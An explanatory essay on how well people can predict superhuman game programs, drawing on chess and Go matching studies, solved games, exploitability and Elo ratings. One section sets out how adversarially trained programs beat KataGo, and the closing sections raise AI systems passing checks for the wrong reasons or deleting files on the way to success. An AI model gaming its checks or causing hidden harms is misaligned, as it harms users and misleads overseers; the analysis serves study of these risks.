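A weaker player with enough time could predict a program's move by working through its calculations by hand. Suppose the program needs a billion elementary operations to choose a move. A person doing one operation per second, without sleep, would need nearly 32 years. Players compete against a clock, so someone that slow is not good at chess in the ordinary sense, even if they predict the move correctly. The argument that a weaker player cannot predict a stronger one therefore doesn't cover predictors who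 have unlimited time.

Running a copy of the program on a computer removes the problem of time, but you and the computer together play as well as Deep Blue. You are no longer the weaker player, so the contradiction in the proof does not arise. This is why Arbital restricts the principle to prediction without machine aid.

The restriction makes a practical difference to developers. They can find out exactly what a program would do in any position they can give it, as long as they can also reproduce any random choices and variations in timing. But they can't find out in advance what it will play in next week's game, because they don't know what the opponent will do, and a game as large as chess has too many possible positions to try them all. For positions they haven't tried, they have to rely on unaided judgement or on patterns in the moves they have seen.

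### Recognizing a good move

The proof applies to predicting a stronger player's move, which is often harder than judging the move afterwards. A player who would never have found a queen sacrifice may easily follow the checkmate that comes three moves later.

This advantage has a limit in chess. If you could recognize the best move on sight, with no other information, you could check all 37 or so legal moves and play the best one. Given enough time on the clock, you would be as strong as the best player. So when weaker players can judge a move they couldn't have found, they must be relying on something besides the move itself, such as the continuation or the knowledge that a strong player chose it. When AlphaGo played move 37, the commentators knew who had chosen it but hadn't seen the continuation, and they couldn't agree on whether it was good.

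The limit is much weaker when there are too many options to go through. Nobody can list and inspect every possible ten-page mathematical proof, so a person might be able to verify a proof line by line but have no chance of finding it. We can't infer from Vinge's principle how often people can check such answers.

### Surprise as a measure of strength

The argument also does not work in reverse. Although a stronger player will make some moves that you don't predict, you can fail to predict the moves of a player who is no stronger than you, such as RandomBlue.

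Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by *Bayesian surprise*, which is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. As a simple heuristic, he proposes that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. RandomBlue is a counterexample if we apply the heuristic to all players, since most of its surprises come from a random number generator.

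Even among players who are trying to win, the proof gives the heuristic little support. The guaranteed number of misses rises with the gap in win probability, but that gap can never exceed 1. Once the stronger player wins every game and you lose every game, the minimum stays at one miss per game, however much stronger that player becomes. People may well find a program far better than AlphaGo harder to predict than AlphaGo, but the proof by contradiction doesn't show this.

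### Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy cites two older results as strongly related to unpredictability. Both set limits on prediction, but neither depends on which party is more capable.

According to *Rice's theorem*, no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given *non-trivial* property. A property of a program's behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

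For example, if you had a method that could decide, for any program, whether it ever prints the word "checkmate", you could also use it to decide whether any program finishes. You would remove the program's printing instructions and add one at the end that prints "checkmate". The altered program would print the word exactly when the original program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no method can decide whether every program finishes, so your method can't exist either.

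The impossibility comes from requiring one method to work for all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from establishing what a particular program does. Yampolskiy (2020) himself says in *On Controllability of AI* that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code. In principle, you can also learn a chess program's move in a given position by running it and waiting, if it always moves within its time limit.

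Rice's theorem also does not depend on the predictor being weaker. It applies equally to a superintelligence that examines programs written by schoolchildren. Vinge's principle, by contrast, applies to a particular pair of players and stops applying if the weaker one improves enough. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy class Rice's theorem as a limit on deduction (what we can work out with certainty) and the unpredictability of superhuman AI as a limit on induction (what we can infer from limited experience).

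*Computational irreducibility* is an idea from the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram. In Yampolskiy's summary, complex behaviours of programs can't be predicted without running the programs. This can affect even very simple systems with no goals, such as *cellular automata*, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. If there is no shortcut to the result, even a superintelligence would have to run the program.

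Skill at the game can take the place of running a good player's program to predict its moves. KataGo chose AlphaGo's move 37, one exchange late, by evaluating the position well, without running any of AlphaGo's code. A separate program could not have found the move this way if AlphaGo's choice had been irreducible in Wolfram's sense, because the only way to predict an irreducible automaton is to run it. Someone who fails to predict AlphaGo may therefore need to get better at Go rather than run its program.

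Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on predicting irreducible systems at a coarser level. They built simpler automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the original systems but not the small details. This resembles knowing that Deep Blue will win without knowing its moves, except that a weak player who expects Deep Blue to win has no such model of the game and relies on the machine's design and record.

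## How many of a superhuman system's moves do people predict in practice?

Vinge's principle guarantees only about one wrong prediction per game, even against a player who nearly always beats you. Researchers therefore have to measure how often people predict wrongly. They usually use a *move-matching rate*, the share of positions in which two players choose the same move. Either player may be a program.

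This statistic helps detect cheating in chess, because a player who secretly consults an engine will match its moves too often. To recognize a suspicious match rate, an investigator has to know how often an honest player of the same strength agrees with the engine. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master, recounts in *Chess and Informatics* (2017) that he took up computer chess after the cheating accusations at the 2006 world championship match.

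### Amateurs and engines

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often human moves matched the first choices of Stockfish, the computer champion at the time, and Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The human moves came from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating was 1525 and about a tenth of players were above 2000. The researchers sorted games by the players' ratings into nine bands, from 1100 to 1900. They excluded the first five moves by each side, which many people know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left, leaving about 500,000 positions in each band.

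In 41.1 percent of positions, players rated about 1900 chose the same move as the strongest version of Stockfish tested. They matched the strongest version of Leela in 46.0 percent. Players rated 1100 matched Stockfish about 5 percentage points less often than players rated 1900 did.

Suppose a 1900-rated player forecasts Stockfish's moves by naming the move they would play themselves, as Yudkowsky said he would do with Kasparov. If 41 percent of these forecasts are right, the player would miss about 24 moves in a 40-move game, far more than the guaranteed minimum of one. If the gap in win probability is 0.99, each miss accounts for about 4 percentage points of it on average, so the typical miss does seem to matter little.

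Stockfish's match rate hardly depended on how strongly it played. It matched the 1900-rated players 39.1 percent of the time when it looked only one move ahead, 35.4 percent at a depth of five moves and 41.1 percent at fifteen. Between depths 11 and 15 its playing strength rose considerably, but its match rate rose by only half a percentage point. Leela's match rate depended much more on strength, and stronger versions matched more often. The weakest version matched 26.3 percent of moves in its best rating band, and the strongest matched 46.0 percent in its own. These figures don't support Yampolskiy's suggestion that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence, although a match rate is a much cruder measure than the Bayesian surprise he had in mind.

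### People are hard to predict too

A 41 percent match rate sounds low, but it needs a comparison. How well can anyone predict an ordinary human player?

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia, a program that predicts a human player's next chess move. It uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but they trained it on human games, 12 million for each rating band. Its best version was right 52.9 percent of the time. Adding a tree search, which makes a program play better, lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

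Later programs have improved on this slowly. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. The original Maia scored 51.6 percent, its successor Maia-2 scored 52.0, a program called Allie scored 55.9, and their own Maia-3 scored 57.1. A person's move also partly depends on the clock and the earlier moves. The model in *Otter* (2026) predicts 55.23 percent of human moves when it takes both into account, while a version that gets only the position predicts 47.61 percent.

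Even a specialized program trained on millions of examples mispredicts more than four in ten human moves. So an observer who mispredicts half of an engine's moves can't conclude from that alone that the engine is doing anything beyond human understanding.

Stronger people are also, up to a point, easier for these programs to predict. In a test reported in *Matilda* (2026), the largest Maia-3 model matched 52.1 percent of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2 percent by players rated 2500 to 2800, but only 58.0 percent by players rated above 2800. The rise makes sense if good players agree on more of their moves, while weaker players make many different mistakes. The fall at the top might be the start of Vingean unpredictability, but it could equally come from a shortage of training games at that level. Maia-3 had also trained on faster games than the ones in this test.

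### The self-taught Go network

In Go, DeepMind made a cleaner comparison between imitating people and beating them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing itself. The researchers also trained a second network of the same design to imitate human games from the KGS server, then tested how often each network's first choice matched the move a professional had played.

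| Network | Training | Professional moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human games | 3 days | 54.3% |
| Self-play, same size | 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-play, twice as large | 40 days | 51.3% |

A network trained to imitate human experts predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, was beating that network within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

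The self-taught network was worse than the imitating network at predicting professionals' moves, but better at predicting who would win the same games. Its error in predicting winners was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the imitating network, on a scale where always answering "50–50" gives an error of 0.25. (A sentence in one version of the paper says the opposite, but the table of errors is clear.) The self-taught network had learned which positions win, which is useful for forecasting results, but its training did not reward learning people's habits.

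In about half of the positions in the table, professionals chose the move that the self-taught network ranked highest, which is a lot of agreement with a system trained without human games. But these are the first choices of the network alone, without any search. The larger network was rated 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search, so the full program must often have chosen a different move. The table doesn't show whether professionals match the moves AlphaGo Zero actually plays more or less often than this.

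### Playing a move and forecasting it

All these rates compare moves that people played with moves that machines preferred. None of the studies tested whether people could predict the machine's move, and their accuracy at that could be higher or lower than these rates.

People asked to predict Stockfish's moves would probably be right more often than their own moves match Stockfish's. The Lichess players were trying to win with only a few minutes on the clock, so some of their moves were mistakes they would never have predicted Stockfish would make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's comparison of the programs offers indirect evidence for this. The version of Maia trained on 1900-rated players matched Stockfish 46 percent of the time over all the test positions, while the players themselves matched it 41.1 percent of the time in their own rating band. Maia picks the move such players are most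 likely to choose, which filters out many individual mistakes. Someone who has studied an engine's games might do better still by learning which moves it tends to play.

People who know they are forecasting a machine may reject the obvious move because they expect something brilliant. They would then predict fewer moves correctly in positions where the obvious move is right.

A match rate also scores only one guess per position. A player who gives the machine's actual move a 30 percent chance and another move 35 percent gets no credit, although the forecast was informative. The Lichess positions come from amateur games. Two engines playing each other would reach different positions, where amateurs might be better or worse at predicting the moves.

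To test this directly, researchers could show people positions from a machine's own games, ask them who will win and how probable each plausible move is, and reward them for accurate move forecasts. This would measure how well the same person predicts the result and the moves, the two halves of Vingean uncertainty. Researchers could also check how much better people's forecasts are than guessing that the machine will play the move they would have chosen themselves.

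### Agreeing on half the moves and losing anyway

Part of the agreement comes from obvious moves, such as recapturing a piece. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how much better the best move was than the second-best in each position. Maia and Leela both matched the human move more often when this difference was large.

Positions at the other extreme have several good moves, and even strong engines choose differently among them. The table shows how often other programs shared the first choice of Stockfish at depth 15.

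| Program | Same first choice |
|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 42% |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 46% |
| Strongest version of Leela tested | 47% |
| Stockfish at depth 5 | 47% |
| Stockfish at depth 11 | 69% |

Leela is superhuman, but it matched Stockfish's moves only one percentage point more often than a program imitating a good amateur did. The best predictor by far was a weaker Stockfish that evaluates positions the same way. If two excellent players choose different moves in more than half of all positions, most of those differences can't hurt either player's results much.

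In a hypothetical 40-move game, 16 of the engine's moves are so obvious that an amateur always agrees with them. The amateur agrees with 6 of the other 24, for an overall match rate of 55 percent. Of the 18 disagreements, 15 are harmless, but the other 3 each lower the amateur's chance of winning by 33 percentage points, so the amateur loses nearly every game. If the amateur studies the engine until they can guess its preference in all 15 harmless cases, they match 37 of the 40 moves, or 92.5 percent, but still lose just as often.

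That studying would also be strangely specific. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero's chess network several times from different random starting points and looked at its preferences in the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings. Black has two main third moves, bringing out a knight (the Berlin defence) or advancing the rook's pawn one square. Many experts today consider them equally good. These are the probabilities the four trained networks gave to each:

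| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Rook's pawn | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each network had a firm preference, and the four split evenly, so becoming a better player would not help you guess which move a given network favours. (The search could still overrule these preferences in a game.)

### Does the surprise wear off?

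If people can learn from superhuman programs, moves that once looked mysterious should become ordinary. Go is a good test because professionals have been able to study such programs since AlphaGo. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a Go program to grade professionals' moves from before and after AlphaGo appeared. The moves got better afterwards, and players also tried new ones more often. Because the grader was a program, "better" means closer in value to the program's own choice. This suggests that professionals now find more of the moves a program would play, but it doesn't measure how often their moves match the program's, since two different moves can have the same value.

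How far this can go depends on whether people can absorb the machine's knowledge. McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero's network for familiar chess ideas, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each idea, they fitted a simple linear formula, called a *probe*, to the network's internal activity on up to 100,000 positions and checked its answers on new ones. They found many human concepts, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. Its relative values for the pieces also converged to roughly the ones in common use.

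AlphaZero's network represents many of the concepts that grandmasters use, but the match is incomplete. As training went on, one standard measure of material became harder to recover from the network's later layers with probes, and most of the patterns that an automatic search found in those layers remain unexplained.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people some of AlphaZero's unnamed concepts. For a given position, they looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the line of play AlphaZero's search chose from lines it had rejected, and treated that direction as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions, which eliminated 97.6 percent of them. They dropped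 27.1 percent of the remainder because human games could account for them as well as AlphaZero's games could.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

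| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Before any teaching, some of the best players in the world found AlphaZero's move a quarter of the time. Amateurs had matched Stockfish more often than that, but in ordinary positions. Match rates depend as much on the choice of positions as on the players, and the way these puzzles were built made them hard. The team looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, even though the stronger version was rated only 75 points higher, enough to score about 61 percent against the weaker one.

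After studying how AlphaZero handles similar positions, the grandmasters found nearly half of the moves. That preparation makes this the closest of these studies to a forecasting test, although the players' task was still to find the best move.

The evidence for learning is suggestive but thin. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, or an average of 0.85 per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average gain about seven standard errors from zero. That is hard to reconcile with their own counts, which imply an ordinary standard error across concepts of at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, which would still be unlikely to arise by chance but is much weaker evidence.

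There was also no comparison group that solved the second set of puzzles without the lessons. The team split the puzzles between the two tests at random, but with only four per concept, one set may well have been easier. The team acknowledges that the first round may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, but thinks experienced grandmasters are less prone to this because they look for non-obvious ideas all the time. If priming explains part of the gain, the players learned something about when to expect a surprising move, but less about which move it would be.

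In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square in the centre but missed a better way to get it there. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Black's pawn move left a small weakness that made a later queen sacrifice work. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever".

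*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, reports that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another. This complicates the scores, because a forecast that allowed several candidates would have given them credit for those moves.

The other observation shows that the scores can also be too high. In the first round, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance in a position where White was a pawn down, but said that a quiet queen move in the follow-up "didn't occur to me". On a later puzzle from the same concept, the player rejected AlphaZero's move because of a reply that AlphaZero did not rate as dangerous. The grandmaster had found the first move without knowing the plan, so a match on a single move can overstate how well a person could predict the next five.

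The programs also keep changing. Monroe and colleagues report that their network design added more than 100 rating points to Leela's strength. If a 75-point difference was enough for two versions of AlphaZero to choose different moves in some positions, a player who had learned to predict the old Leela's moves would probably have to relearn some of them.

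## What does confidence in the result rest on?

A player who mispredicts half of Stockfish's moves can still be confident of losing to it. As the RandomBlue comparison showed, that confidence can't come from predicting individual moves. The strongest basis for it would be a proof that the system can't lose, and the next strongest would be a calculated limit on how much any opponent could win from it. Most systems have neither, so people rely on ratings or just on a record of past wins.

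### Proof

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues ran dozens of computers on the game almost continuously from 1989. They announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. According to the Associated Press (2007), their program can get at least a draw against any opponent, playing either colour.

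A proof that a program never loses is much smaller than the full game tree, because it has to cover every move the opponent might make but only the one move the program will play in each position. If every turn has 10 legal moves, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 turns, but only 10 of those turns belong to the opponent, so the proof has to cover only 10¹⁰ sequences. Proving that the game is a draw takes one such proof for each colour.

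The proof covers every possible opponent, including unfamiliar players and programs designed to beat this one. Anyone who trusts the proof can be certain that the program won't lose without knowing which piece it will move next.

The proof does not guarantee a win. How often the program wins depends on how often its opponents make mistakes. The guarantee also assumes that the program follows the strategy in the proof, which a programming error could prevent.

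Without a perfect reference, people can badly misjudge how close a strong program is to perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) recounts an example from awari, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. Romein and Bal used a database of perfect play to check two of the top awari programs, Marvin and Softwari. People had assumed both programs were almost perfect, but they chose a correct move in only 82 and 87 percent of cases. Presumably no opponent had been good enough to punish their incorrect moves reliably.

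### A limit on what any opponent can win

No poker player can be guaranteed never to lose, because even perfect play loses when the cards are bad. A program can still have a limit on its average losses. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially weakly solved" a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. "Weakly" means the solution tells you how to play from the start of the game, but not from every situation that bad play could lead to. "Essentially" means the strategy isn't quite perfect, but its flaws are too small to matter in practice.

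The measure of those flaws is *exploitability*, the amount that the best possible opponent would win on average, beyond what that opponent would win if both sides played perfectly. In symbols, following *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026):

exploitability(σ) = max over τ of u(σ, τ) − v*

Here σ is the system's strategy, τ is any strategy the opponent could choose, u is the opponent's average winnings, and v* is the opponent's average winnings under perfect play.

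If you play rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round and choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, your opponent should always play paper. Paper beats your rock in half of the rounds, loses to your scissors in a quarter and ties in the rest, so the opponent gains 25 cents a round on average. The opponent would average zero if both sides played perfectly, so your exploitability is 25 cents. If you choose among the three at random with equal probability, your exploitability is zero.

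The subtraction matters in games where one seat is better than the other. In heads-up limit hold'em, the dealer has an advantage of about 0.1 *big blinds* per hand, according to course slides from Swarthmore College, so a player in the other seat can lose that much on average without making a mistake. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.)

The slides put the exploitability of the 2015 strategy at less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. Suppose an opponent knows the strategy completely and plays perfectly against it for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour. Over those 61 million or so hands, the opponent's expected profit is at most 61,000 big blinds. If a typical hand swings the result by 5 big blinds, luck will typically move the total by about 39,000, so even this opponent has about a 6 percent chance of being behind at the end. The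 slides give a similar figure, 5 percent.

This is a statement about averages, and the result of any single hand is still mostly luck. It also limits losses without guaranteeing large wins. Against someone who always plays rock, the random strategy in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even, while a player who noticed the habit would win every round. The 2015 limit therefore doesn't show how much the poker program, Cepheus, wins from ordinary players. Its makers had to measure that separately, and the extended version of the paper, *Heads up limit poker is solved* (2017), adds results against people and other programs.

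Nobody has either kind of guarantee for Go on a full-sized board, so confidence in a Go program has to come from games it has played. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that calculating exploitability exactly is feasible only in some small games, whereas Go has approximately 10¹⁷² possible positions.

### Ratings

The usual way to turn past games into a forecast is the *Elo rating*, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

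E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The AlphaGo Zero paper rates the program at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, a version from a few months earlier, at 4,858. The difference is 327 points, so AlphaGo Zero's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.8175)), or about 0.87. DeepMind had the two programs play 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89. The forecast was close, and you can make it from the two ratings without knowing how to play Go.

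The formula rests on the strong assumption that odds multiply from one pairing to the next. A lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so adding rating differences multiplies the odds. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B does the same against C, then A should beat C nine times for every loss, even if A and C have never met. Players can therefore get a useful rating without playing everyone.

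The rating formula also gives probabilities that people have no practical way to check. AlphaGo Zero's network without any search is rated 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program. By the formula, the network alone would win about one game in 211,000. Nobody has to play that many games to get the figure, because a chain of intermediate opponents connects the two ratings. If the odds don't multiply exactly at every link, the figure could be wrong by a large factor.

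### A record of wins

Sometimes the only evidence is a list of past results. The AlphaGo Zero paper reports that AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against the strongest human professionals. You can use this record to estimate how high its loss rate against such players could be, but not to conclude that it never loses to them.

If the program loses each game with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 60 straight wins is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 4.9 percent. Any higher loss rate would have produced such a run less than one time in twenty. For n games without a loss, this value of p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Here it gives 3/60, or 5 percent.

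The table applies the exact version of this calculation to other results from the AlphaGo programs. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee, so the limit for that match is the loss rate at which it would have a 5% chance of losing at most one game out of five.

| Record | Highest plausible loss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, 5–0 | 45% |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 4–1 | 66% |
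| AlphaGo Master online, 60–0 | 4.9% |
| AlphaGo Zero against the version that beat Lee, 100–0 | 3.0% |

AlphaGo's 4–1 score against Lee Sedol doesn't by itself rule out that it would have lost most of a longer series, though there was other evidence of its strength, including later versions' results. Rare failures are hard to rule out even with a perfect record. You would need about 3,000 straight wins to be 95% confident that a program loses less than one game in a thousand.

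I would trust a bare record less than a rating, mainly because the record ignores who the opponents were. Sixty wins against beginners would give the same 5 percent limit as sixty wins against champions. The limit applies only to further games against similar opponents under similar conditions. A professional with several months to study AlphaGo Master might have had a better chance than those who played it online.

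### Forecasts without a relevant record

Before March 2016, AlphaGo had no public record against anyone of Lee's strength, and many experts expected Lee to win. They could study its games against Fan Hui from the previous October, but Fan was much weaker than Lee, and DeepMind kept improving the program after those games. The AlphaGo Zero paper rates the version that beat Fan at 3,144 and the one that beat Lee at 3,739. By the Elo formula, the newer version would score about 97 percent against the older one. So the experts may have judged the October games quite accurately and still been wrong about the March match.

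DeepMind could see those improvements, yet Google said the final score surprised its own team too. Games between versions of a program show which version is better, but they are a poor guide to how any version will do against a person none of them has played.

A match in July 2026 surprised people in the opposite direction. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, so he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that many experts had said even one win for Shin would be a success, and that some analysts thought he might need six stones. Shin lost the first game and won the other two.

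The experts weren't necessarily wrong about the odds. A player who won only 14 percent of such games would still win at least two out of three about one time in twenty. Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

The computer estimates for the match also need careful reading. Shin started the third game with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning, yet he had already lost one game with the same handicap. An estimate like that probably gives the chance of winning if a player as strong as KataGo took over Shin's side, rather than Shin's own chance.

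KataGo's second move in the first game was also one that neither a rating nor a win estimate would lead you to expect. It put a stone three spaces from one of Shin's corner stones, which people rarely do. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes Shin as saying that the move may have cost KataGo about a point but made his past month of preparation "useless". If he is right, the move was slightly inferior but still helped KataGo win, because he hadn't predicted it.

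### Opponents trained to win

Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. The program won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which the team estimates KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, the program still won 72 percent of 50 games. The program plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger that a human player would notice. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones.

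KataGo's developers began training it on such positions in December 2022, and the original attacker gradually stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and found new attackers that beat each of them. At 65,536 simulations per move, KataGo's network from May 2024 lost 56 percent of games, and a version hardened through nine rounds of attack and defence lost 42 percent. A program that used a transformer, a different type of neural network, lost 78 percent. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two types of network and cut the attack's success from 70 to 24 percent, but it measured this on 24 games that Wang's team had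 supplied, not against an attacker trained to beat the new network. KataGo itself adopted transformers in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights, which is encouraging but isn't a test against a new attacker.

These results contradict the assumption behind Elo ratings, because no single rating for the attacker can fit all of them. From the 1,000 games alone, the Elo formula would rate the attacker about 620 points above KataGo. But KataGo is far stronger than human professionals, and professionals are far stronger than the amateurs who beat the attacker.

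The record of wins was misleading too. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Applying the rule of three to all that experience would have given an upper limit only on how often KataGo loses to people playing ordinary Go.

An attacker's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible opponent must do at least as well. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, two perfect players who each take Black half the time average 0.5. KataGo could beat any professional in the world, but its exploitability at 4,096 simulations was at least 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5, assuming that the attacker also took each colour equally often.

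KataGo's own evaluation of the game would not have helped. In the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often changed only one move before the attacker captured the ring. AlphaGo had made a milder version of the same mistake in game 4 against Lee.

It is still reasonable to bet on KataGo in an even game against a professional who plays in the usual way. But a forecast that KataGo will win is incomplete unless it describes the opponent. Only proofs and limits on exploitability apply regardless of the opponent.

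### General models

For a general model, such as a chatbot that answers questions and writes programs, the task changes as well as the circumstances. The usual evidence is a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed collection of test tasks. If a model passes 80 percent of them, the obvious forecast is that it has an 80 percent chance of passing the next one. This forecast is calibrated as long as the next task comes from the same mix, but it doesn't discriminate at all, since every task gets the same number.

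*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that benchmark scores have poorly predicted success on individual tasks, even those within the same benchmark. One difficulty is that a small change in a task's presentation can produce a very different result. Go programs have weak spots too, but there is only one way to present a Go position, apart from rotating it, reflecting it or swapping the colours of the stones.

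The paper proposes to describe each task by what it demands. It uses 18 rubrics, each of which places tasks on a scale for one kind of ability or knowledge, and describes models by their levels on the same scales. A separate program, called an *assessor*, then uses a task's demands and how easy its answer is to guess to predict whether a given model will succeed. *Scales++* (2025) builds on this method. It has the language model GPT-4o rate each task from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science.

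Here is an invented example of how this can help. A model passes 80 of 100 tasks. It passes 74 of the 76 tasks that demand little spatial reasoning, but only 6 of the other 24. Always predicting success would be right 80 percent of the time, while predicting success on the first group and failure on the second would be right 92 percent of the time. An assessor's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with the accuracy of always predicting success. An accuracy of 92 percent is useful here, but would be worthless for a model that passes 92 percent of its tasks.

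This resembles an Elo rating, with the task in place of the opponent and many numbers in place of one. Using many numbers is an improvement because a single rating would hide that a model is excellent at logic but poor at spatial reasoning. The method also shares some of Elo's weaknesses. An assessor learns from benchmark tasks and may not predict as well on tasks chosen because the model fails at them. When another language model rates the demands, its mistakes become part of the forecast.

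A proof or a limit on exploitability is much harder to imagine for a general model. The checkers proof could cover every opponent because the rules define every move an opponent can make, but nobody has a list of everything people might ask a general model to do.

The rules of checkers also determine who won. For most of the tasks people give a general model, somebody first has to decide what counts as success, and the forecast covers only what they wrote down. If an assessor predicts that a model will write a program that passes its tests, that forecast doesn't cover whether the model will delete some of your files along the way.

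## Is a predicted success enough for safety?

If you correctly predict that a system will succeed, you know that it will reach the stated result. You don't know what else it will do on the way, or what its failures will cost. Predicting success is enough for safety only if three conditions hold:

- The measured result covers everything we care about.
- The system pursues that result, and not a look-alike that happens to score well.
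- The remaining failures are tolerable.

Chess meets all three conditions. If a program wins within the rules, hardly anyone minds how. It can give up its queen or move its king across the board without hurting anybody, as long as it acts only on the board. The rules determine who won, so programmers can check their program against the real result. If the program loses, the harm is limited to that game.

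Even in board games, whether a predicted win is enough depends on what people want. AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, so it would have been a poor choice for someone whose prize grew with every point.

Most work is less like chess. Take a service that changes airline bookings. The passenger wants the right flight, the correct price and honest answers, and the airline wants the service to follow its refund rules. A check of only the final booking misses much of this, and training the system to pass that check may produce bookings that pass for the wrong reasons. Failures can also be expensive. If each success saves $10 and each failure costs $2,000, a service that succeeds 99 percent of the time loses about $10 per task on average.

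### Harm inside the success rate

Suppose that a system succeeds on 99 percent of its tasks, and that people have estimated this figure properly. One success in fifty uses a harmful means. Out of 10,000 tasks, you would expect:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Success by acceptable means | 9,702 |
| Success by harmful means | 198 |
| Failure | 100 |

Suppose a system succeeds at 99 percent of its tasks, but one success in fifty uses harmful means. About 2 percent of tasks then end in a harmful success, nearly twice as many as fail. A customer who gives the system 100 tasks has about an 86 percent chance of at least one harmful success. Raising the success rate to 99.9 percent wouldn't help if one success in fifty still used harmful means, because the share of harmful tasks would rise very slightly.

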